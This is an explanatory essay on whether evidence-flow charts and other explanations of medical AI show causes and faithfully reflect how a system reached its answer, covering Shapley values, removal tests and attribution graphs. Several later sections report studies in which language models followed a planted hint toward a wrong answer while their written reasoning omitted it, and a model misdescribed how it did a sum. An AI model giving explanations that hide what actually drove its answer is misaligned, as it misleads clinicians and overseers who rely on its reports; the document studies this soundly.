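| Deaths | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 45 of 150 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 3 of 100 (3%) | 28 of 700 (4%) |
| All patients | 48 of 250 (19.2%) | 48 of 750 (6.4%) |

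Treated patients died three times as often as untreated patients, so the treatment counts as 3.5 decibans of evidence for death. A chart would draw a fairly thick line from the treatment to the prediction of death, even though the treatment saves lives.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, set out the usual correction, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He writes do(treatment) for a treatment that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes. In this example, the formula is:

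P(death | do(treatment)) = Σ P(death | treatment, severity) × P(severity)

The sum weights the risk of death at each level of severity by that level's share of all patients (20% severe, 80% mild), instead of its share of treated patients. The risk comes to 8.4% if everyone gets the treatment (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%) and 11.2% if nobody does. The correction works here because severity is in the records and is the only factor that affects both treatment and death. Hospital staff seldom know whether their records include every such factor.

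A treatment can be both a sign of severity and a cause of harm. In an example from Kyrimi and colleagues, the first finding listed in support of coagulopathy is that the patient received at least 500 ml of fluid before reaching hospital. Paramedics tend to give more fluid to patients who have lost more blood, so receiving this much is a sign of serious injury. Large amounts of fluid also dilute the proteins that make blood clot. A doctor deciding whether to give more can't tell from the label "very important" how much of the weight comes from the injury and how much from the fluid's effect on clotting.

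### Explaining away

A line can also connect two diseases that don't affect each other. For example, a cold and an allergy could each explain a patient's sneezing. Once a doctor has seen the sneezing, confirming one makes the other less probable, which statisticians call explaining away.

Suppose that 20% of patients with chest pain have a heart attack and 10% have a pulmonary embolism, independently of each other. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that troponin rises whenever a patient has either condition and never otherwise. It then rises in 28% of patients, and the probability of embolism in a patient with raised troponin is 0.10 ÷ 0.28, or about 36%. If a scan of the patient's coronary arteries then confirms a heart attack, that accounts for the raised troponin, and the probability of embolism falls back to 10%.

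The chart would show the heart attack as 7.0 decibans of evidence against embolism, with a line almost as thick as the 7.8-deciban line for a swollen calf. Doctors are unlikely to conclude that heart attacks prevent embolisms, but they might well conclude that the scan had almost ruled one out. The scan has only cancelled the suspicion raised by the troponin test, returning the patient to her initial 10% probability of embolism, which may be high enough to justify looking for a clot. If the scan had come before the troponin test, the chart would have shown no line from it to embolism.

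### What Shapley values can say about causes

Researchers disagree about which patients' values SHAP should substitute for an input it leaves out, and the disagreement is partly about causes.

A hypothetical model gives a score of 1 to patients with an asthma diagnosis and 0 to everyone else. Half of all patients have the diagnosis, and exactly these patients also have an inhaler on their medication list, which the model does not use. The average score is 0.5, so an explanation of an asthma patient's score must account for the 0.5 above the average.

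| | Asthma diagnosis | Inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional version | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional version | 0.50 | 0 |

The conditional version fills in missing values from patients who share the findings already entered. If the software starts with the inhaler, it draws values only from patients with asthma, so the score rises to 1 and the software attributes the increase to the inhaler. The interventional version draws the missing values from all patients, so entering the inhaler does not change the score.

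Janzing and colleagues work through the same arithmetic with two unnamed variables. They argue for the interventional version because an input that the model does not use should get no credit. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it using the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is the correct definition, not just an approximation.

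*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both the conditional and interventional versions. The conditional version needs an extra model of how the features are related. The interventional version runs the model on combinations that were not in its training data, such as a patient with an inhaler and no asthma, and the output may be meaningless. The inhaler also arguably deserves some credit, since it carries the same information as the diagnosis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who presents Shapley values state which version they calculated, and a chart designer could do so in the legend.

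But neither version is enough for a doctor choosing a treatment. The intervention in an "interventional" Shapley value is a change to a number that goes into the program, not a treatment given to the patient. Janzing and colleagues say they don't mean causes "in the real world outside the computer". In the pneumonia model, asthma would get an interventional Shapley value that counts towards survival, and the value would be correct because the model does use asthma that way.

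*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal links between the features to split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. If a model's inputs included both asthma and intensive care, and its designer specified that asthma leads to intensive care, the method could show how much of asthma's apparent benefit came through that care. But the method still explains only the model's prediction, and the designer has to know the causal links beforehand.

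### Diagnosis needs evidence, treatment needs effects

In diagnosis, it usually does no harm that an evidence weight doesn't show a cause. Symptoms are effects of a disease, so a doctor who infers a clot from a swollen calf is reasoning from effect to cause, and the finding doesn't need to cause the disease. Troponin is one of the best signs of a heart attack, though it doesn't cause one. Even the asthma line can help a hospital forecast deaths if it will keep sending asthma patients to intensive care.

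This defence has exceptions. Evidence can make a disease probable without making it the reason the patient feels ill. A man's age and weight might make diabetes likely, but diabetes probably doesn't explain the painful knee he came in with. *Interpretable Severity Scoring of Pelvic Trauma Through Automated Fracture Detection* mentions algorithms that address this by assessing whether a disease causes the patient's symptoms, and reports that they reached expert accuracy. Some weights also depend on local habits. A missing urea test is a good sign only where doctors skip the test for healthy-looking patients, so the line would be wrong in a hospital that tests everyone.

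In treatment and prevention, a doctor wants to know what effect an action will have, and she can't learn this from evidence weights. A chart of heart-attack risk might include a line from blood-pressure tablets to higher risk, because people who take them have usually had high blood pressure. A patient who stopped taking his tablets to remove that line would be worse off.

Eyes of Watson answered questions about both diagnosis and treatment. For the 61-year-old woman with chest pain and a heart murmur, a thick line from a tear in the aortic wall to aortic dissection gives the kind of evidence a diagnosis needs. If the next question is how to treat her, the possible answers might include an operation and drugs to lower her blood pressure. A thick line from the tear to the operation might mean that medical texts often mention the two together, that surgeons usually operate on such patients,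 or that such patients live longer if they have the operation. Only the last is a reason to operate. If the line represented a guideline based on clinical trials, those trials could provide causal evidence, but the doctor would need to see which guideline it was. The published account of the system doesn't describe weights based on such guidelines.

The best action may also address a diagnosis that has little evidence to support it. A doctor may rightly order a scan when the chance of embolism is 10%, because missing an embolism could kill the patient.

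A similar gap exists in a program for COVID-19 patients, which predicts whether a patient needs hospital care or can stay at home. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians its predictions with three kinds of explanation. The "correct" answer for each patient was what doctors had decided during the pandemic. The explanations could show which findings went with admission in the past, but not which patients benefited from it. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions contradicted the original decision. Even if the clinicians accepted every prediction that matched the original decision, they accepted 72% of those that contradicted it. In some of these cases they may have had good reason to disagree with the earlier doctors, but the data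 can't show how many.

### What a causal display would need

A display would need a causal graph to support a treatment decision. Each arrow in such a graph means that one thing affects another. For the pneumonia patients, arrows would run from asthma to intensive care and to the severity of the pneumonia, and from both of these to death. A Bayesian network looks like a causal graph, but it can predict well with arrows that don't represent causes, so the designer has to justify treating each arrow as a cause.

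The display would also have to show its assumptions, above all that the records include everything that influenced both who got the treatment and who died. It would need to estimate the treatment's effect, for example as a 20% risk of death at home and 5% in intensive care, with the uncertainty of each. Where no comparable patients went without the treatment, the estimate has to come from another source or be left blank. Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding care at random to get better data is usually unethical.

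The result would look more like two risks side by side than a flow chart. It would also take more effort to read, and clinicians may not like it. In the Italian study, clinicians rated a Bayesian network as less understandable and less useful for decisions than SHAP. However, Bergomi and colleagues concede that the training may have been inadequate, and they did not test a causal model.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to produce, and they look causal because they show what change to a patient's data would change the prediction. The 2026 review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* says such systems demonstrate the effects of alternative interventions. They do so only if the model's inputs are causes and the model has estimated their effects correctly. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* is more careful about attributions, a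 related kind of explanation. It says they don't by themselves identify a mechanism or an effective treatment.

An example in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of reading a model's explanation as advice about treatment. The model predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. According to the counterfactual explanation, one patient would no longer be in the top 5% for risk if she had a slower pulse, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen in the air the staff gave her. That is fine as a description of the model, because patients who need less oxygen are usually healthier, but a nurse who followed it as advice would turn down the oxygen of a patient who is struggling to breathe.

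In the study, 39 nurses and physicians saw five invented cases with counterfactual explanations, attributions and written rules. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the increase in their trust at 0.54 for attributions and 0.37 for counterfactuals, a significant difference after adjustment (p = .007). They also said attributions were easier to understand. Eighteen participants wanted several kinds of explanation together, and 15 of them wanted counterfactuals included. The study collected opinions about explanations, and both the model and an expert who checked the cases rated every patient as high-risk, so it can't show whether counterfactuals help clinicians reject wrong advice or choose a better treatment.

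Other work has looked at whether the suggested changes make medical sense. In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), experts who assessed counterfactual explanations for ECGs wanted them to match known disease mechanisms, since a change can flip the prediction without corresponding to anything that happens in a heart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar demand of explanations from language models, since rewording a case does not change the patient's condition. In *Show Me How* (2025), 34 people without expertise used a chatbot that turned counterfactuals into advice on lowering the risk of heart disease. Following such advice will lower a patient's predicted risk, even if the actual risk stays the same because what the patient changed was not a cause.

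Brown and colleagues could have tested this directly by asking participants whether less oxygen would make the patient safer. Nearly all would presumably have said no. A harder test would use a treatment whose effect participants didn't already know.

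## Whether the chart shows how the system reached its answer

The counterfactual about oxygen was at least true of the program, but some explanations give sensible reasons that had little to do with the program's answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the answer.

Whether the chart is faithful matters when the doctor in the chest-pain example discounts the line from the old calf swelling, because she is assuming that the software would have ranked embolism lower without the swelling. If the chart is unfaithful, the software might have ranked embolism first anyway, for a reason the chart doesn't show, and she would have corrected the wrong thing.

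*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions for language models' explanations that also suit charts. Each reason shown must affect the answer, and no important cause may be missing. The paper also requires the reasoning to be sound, although it accepts that a model can reason badly. A faithful chart of bad reasoning would show the flaws, which would be useful to a doctor.

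### Three kinds of system

With a Bayesian network, the software can calculate the evidence weights from the same conditional probabilities it uses to reach the diagnosis. When findings overlap, the chart only summarizes that calculation, but anyone who has the network can check the chart against it. If the network contains a wrong probability for troponin, a faithful chart will reproduce the error.

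A neural network doesn't record how much a finding such as a swollen calf counted towards its answer, so attribution software has to work out a weight afterwards. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, but only because SHAP divides that difference among the features. The network itself may not have reached its output by adding up separate contributions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, point out that SHAP and LIME show which features influenced a prediction most but not what associations the model learned.

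Three hypothetical programs show the difference. Each gives a patient with both a fast pulse and low blood oxygen 20 points towards embolism. The SHAP values use a patient with neither sign as the baseline.

| Program's rule | SHAP value of each finding | Fall in score if one finding is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each finding | 10 | 10 |
| 20 points only if both are present | 10 | 20 |
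| 20 points if either is present | 10 | 0 |

The three charts would be identical. A doctor who doubted the oxygen reading would need to know which rule the program used, and the lines don't show it.

When the system is a language model, the chart may come from the model's written reasoning, as in ReTrace and ReasonDiag. That text may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the program that turns the text into a diagram may represent it incorrectly.

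Line widths are a particular problem because the wording of a step is a poor guide to its influence. In an example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model working on a competition geometry problem wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The two steps look equally important, but only the later one had a large effect, raising the probability that the model would reach its final answer by 0.42.

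### The removal test

A hospital can test a chart's faithfulness by changing the patient's record and running the software again:

1. Run the system on the full record, and note the probability of the diagnosis and the width of each line.
2. Take out one finding everywhere it appears, and leave the rest of the record alone.
3. Run the system again with the same settings. If its answers vary from run to run, repeat both versions several times.
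4. Convert the change in probability into the units of the lines, and compare it with the width of that finding's line.
5. Put the finding back and test the others, first singly and then in related groups.

The tester has to decide whether "taking out" a finding means treating it as unexamined or as normal. In the embolism example with independent findings, a swollen calf has a likelihood ratio of 6, or 7.8 decibans. If the tester treats the calf as unexamined, the ratio becomes 1 and the total changes by 7.8 decibans, which matches the line. If the tester records the calf as normal, which is true of 70% of patients with an embolism and 95% of those without, the ratio becomes 0.74 and counts slightly against embolism. The total then changes by 9.1 decibans, which is more than the line shows even though the line is correct.

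The test also needs a control, since deleting any text can change a language model's answer. *ICE* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of each removal with the effect of removing random text. If deleting the patient's postcode changes the answer as often as deleting her troponin result, the chart's troponin line has not passed the test.

Suppose a chart shows a 72% probability of embolism for a patient whose starting probability was 10%. The line from her ultrasound report, which describes a clot in a leg vein, carries 40% of the drawn weight (about 5.5 of 13.6 decibans). If that evidence were independent of the rest, removing the report would lower the probability to about 42%. When a tester removes it, the probability falls only to 70%.

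The chart may still be right. Somebody had also entered "leg-vein clot" on the patient's problem list, and that entry has a line of the same width. Either entry alone adds 10.5 decibans, but having both adds only 0.4 more. The Shapley average gives each entry half the total.

| Removed from the record | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Ultrasound report | 70% |
| Problem-list entry | 70% |
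| Both | 17% |

Removing both entries shows how much the system relied on the clot. If the probability had stayed near 70% without them, the chart would have been unfaithful. The tester could also keep only the ultrasound report, which would raise the probability from 10% to about 55%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses both tests on written reasoning, removing each step in turn and then presenting each step alone.

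The overlap also matters to the doctor. If she learns that the ultrasound belonged to another patient, she should discount the problem-list line as well as the ultrasound's 40% of the weight. The problem-list entry probably came from the same scan.

### Removal tests on medical questions

Two studies from 2026 removed findings from medical exam questions to see whether language models relied on the reasons they gave. The models wrote their reasons as text, but a chart made from that text would repeat any faults in it.

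The newer study, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026), gave six models 150 questions. Each model answered and listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Removing the facial features did not change GPT-4o-mini's answer, but removing the heart defect did.

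Exam questions often contain overlapping clues to the same diagnosis, so 77% of the lines on a chart would not necessarily be irrelevant to the answer. The 23.3% could also be too high. When Bolla and colleagues asked each unchanged question ten times, about 88% of a model's answers to a question agreed on average. If answers varied as much in the removal runs, some would have changed with nothing removed, and the score doesn't account for that. Bolla and colleagues also count DiGeorge syndrome as an influential concept in the newborn's case, although it was the model's own conclusion and does not appear in their summary of the question.

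Bolla and colleagues also found that the listed concepts mattered less for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). They suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain more clues than the model needs, and that a model that is unsure of its answer will change it for almost any reason.

The study by Afolabi and colleagues appeared in March and covered three commercial models and 100 questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out these quotations one step at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They call this a lower bound because the method can't detect steps that work together. For example, one sample question in the paper describes a baby boy with repeated infections, pale skin,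 silver hair and unusual white blood cells. All of these point to one rare syndrome, so a good doctor would probably reach the same diagnosis without the silver hair.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would be strange if the models had used the quoted findings. But they compared two rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT's published figures imply that removals spoiled roughly 5% of its 92 right answers and corrected 33% of its 8 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points.

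Deleting steps from the reasoning gives similar results to deleting findings from the question. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems and found that more than 90% of their reasoning steps could each be deleted on their own without changing the answer. One reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a model can have several internal routes to an answer. If it knows that 12 × 12 = 144, it can still give 12 as the square root of 144 after that line is deleted from its working.

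### Influences missing from the explanation

A more convincing test is to add an influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a sentence to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models then chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations and almost none of those from ChatGPT and Gemini.

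Overlapping clues can't explain this result, because the hint clearly changed the answers. A chart drawn from the explanations would have shown lines from the patient's findings and usually none from the hint. In a hospital, the hint might be a colleague's mistaken guess in a referral letter. However, models learn to follow instructions, and a plain statement of the "correct" answer resembles an instruction, so subtler influences may have less effect. The same models were barely affected when the researchers put the right answer in the same position in every example.

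The results resemble those of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic's 2025 study of models that write long reasoning before answering. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is.

Some researchers argue that an unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it from textbook medicine. If the reasons are medically sound and true of the patient, the doctor can still use them to check the diagnosis. This argument is fair for a single patient, but it fails when the doctor uses the chart to predict where the system will go wrong, because she would be watching for errors in reasoning that the system didn't use.

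Others point out that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, which would tie the text more closely to the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks and ask developers to test each use. In their sample of 35 medical AI papers that used written reasoning, 14 relied on it as an account of how the model worked. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current tests and adds that scoring explanations for correctness and completeness can't fill that gap.

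### Clinical reasoning graphs

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, turned language models' reasoning into something close to an evidence-flow chart. The study used 750 written analyses from five models working on 50 published cases under three sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 converted each analysis into a graph whose lines join findings to the diagnoses they support or count against. The graphs don't assign widths to these lines. In one graph, the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is the leading diagnosis, at 60% confidence, until several findings, including nodules and enlarged lymph nodes, count against it. Sarcoidosis then becomes the leading diagnosis, at 65%.

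Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the text and judged 98.4% of the lines correct. But the same text can be graphed in more than one way. When Claude Opus 4.7 converted 20 of the same analyses, its graphs had an average similarity of 0.593 to GPT-5.4's, on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-5.4's own repeat conversions scored 0.825. A doctor who sees only one of these graphs would not know how much another program's version might differ.

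The main question was whether a model reasons in similar ways about similar patients, as expert doctors are believed to do. The graphs were about as similar for clinically similar cases (average similarity 0.475) as for dissimilar ones (0.472). Current models still diagnose about 60–70% of complex cases correctly, and Patel describes this combination as competence without consistency.

The similarity measure is weak, as Patel acknowledges. Most of the score reflects the form of the graphs, and graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466. A version that compared only the medical content averaged 0.43 when GPT-5.4 converted the same text twice, so it could easily miss real similarities. Patel therefore claims only that the study detected no stable pattern in the graphs, not that the models have none. The study also did not compare the models with doctors working on the same cases.

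These graphs show the reasoning the models wrote down, so they don't test whether that reasoning is faithful to how the models reached their answers. A model could give different reasons for two similar patients and be faithful both times. But a hospital that has checked the chart for one patient with kidney disease shouldn't assume that the next patient's chart will follow the same pattern.

### Evidence that arrives over time

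On a ward, results arrive one after another and the system has to decide when it has enough, whereas exam questions provide all the information at once. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision with 1,050 cases from published reports. Nine models received the observations one at a time, about 26 per case, and after each one could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Other language models had marked the point at which the evidence first ruled out all the wrong diagnoses. Feng and colleagues call a mismatch between that point and the model's decision "evidence-value misalignment".

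Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6%. Some of the larger models often waited too long instead. Turning on extended reasoning made seven models answer early in at least 94% of cases. Blocking early answers raised accuracy in the affected cases by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. A chart drawn when a model answers early could be perfectly faithful and still have no line from the result that would have changed the diagnosis.

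When Feng and colleagues rearranged the observations before the marked point, 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. Order can't change a Bayesian network's final probability, but it often changed these models' diagnoses, or whether they gave one at all. Early answers probably explain much of this, since a model that stops after five observations will have seen a different set in each order. When a model reached the marked point in both orders, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were almost the same.

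Another experiment compared repeated findings with irrelevant text. Neither adds information, yet the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. If a record mentions the same swollen calf three times, the second and third mentions should have no weight, but a language model may still give them some.

The study is a limited guide to hospital use because published cases don't represent ordinary patients and people reviewed only some of the marked points. It also measured the models' decisions and probabilities, not their explanations. Feng and colleagues built a system that requires a model to cite exact passages from the record before submitting a diagnosis, and that runs other checks. Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models. The citation check confirms that a passage is in the record, but not that it led the model to its diagnosis.

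### Tracing influence inside the model

Unlike these tests, which all work from outside the model, an attribution graph shows part of what happens inside it. To build one, researchers first train a "replacement model", described in *Circuit Tracing*, which imitates part of the original with components that are easier to interpret. These components, called features, might respond to a word, a symptom or a disease. The graph links the words of the question to active features, and links those features to one another and to possible next words.

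According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), each line's weight is the activity of the first feature multiplied by that feature's influence on the second. In an invented example, an activity of 3 and an influence of 0.5 would give a weight of 1.5. These weights measure influence within the program, not how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, although the drawing may look like an evidence-flow chart.

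Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their medical example, which *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses, involved preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy with high blood pressure. The model had to choose which further symptom to ask about, and its first choice was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The chart's lines ran from the words of the case through features for preeclampsia to "visual disturbances". If the model had only associated words with one another, the lines should have skipped those features.

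The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features and ran the model again. Its first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. This test removes an intermediate step. It can avoid the problem of overlapping findings because it blocks the idea of preeclampsia whichever finding led to it.

Attribution graphs can also show that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a rough estimate based on similar sums with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

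But these graphs leave out a great deal. The full version has millions of lines, too many to read, so researchers have to select a few. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the difference appears in the graph as "error nodes", which *circuit-tracer*, a software package on PyPI for making the graphs, includes in its calculations. These nodes can affect the answer, but they can't be given a medical label because they have no medical meaning. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, as *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains. Those patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on, so the graph can't explain why the model drew on the blood pressure rather than something else.

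Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. Researchers can check a line in a graph by changing the feature in the original model, as they did with preeclampsia, but this doesn't show what the graph leaves out. Each graph also covers only one question. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a graph can justify trust only in that type of diagnosis in that type of case.

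Making such a graph requires access to the model's internal workings, which hospitals don't have for most commercial systems. But they can run the removal test on any system that lets them edit a copy of a record and resubmit it.
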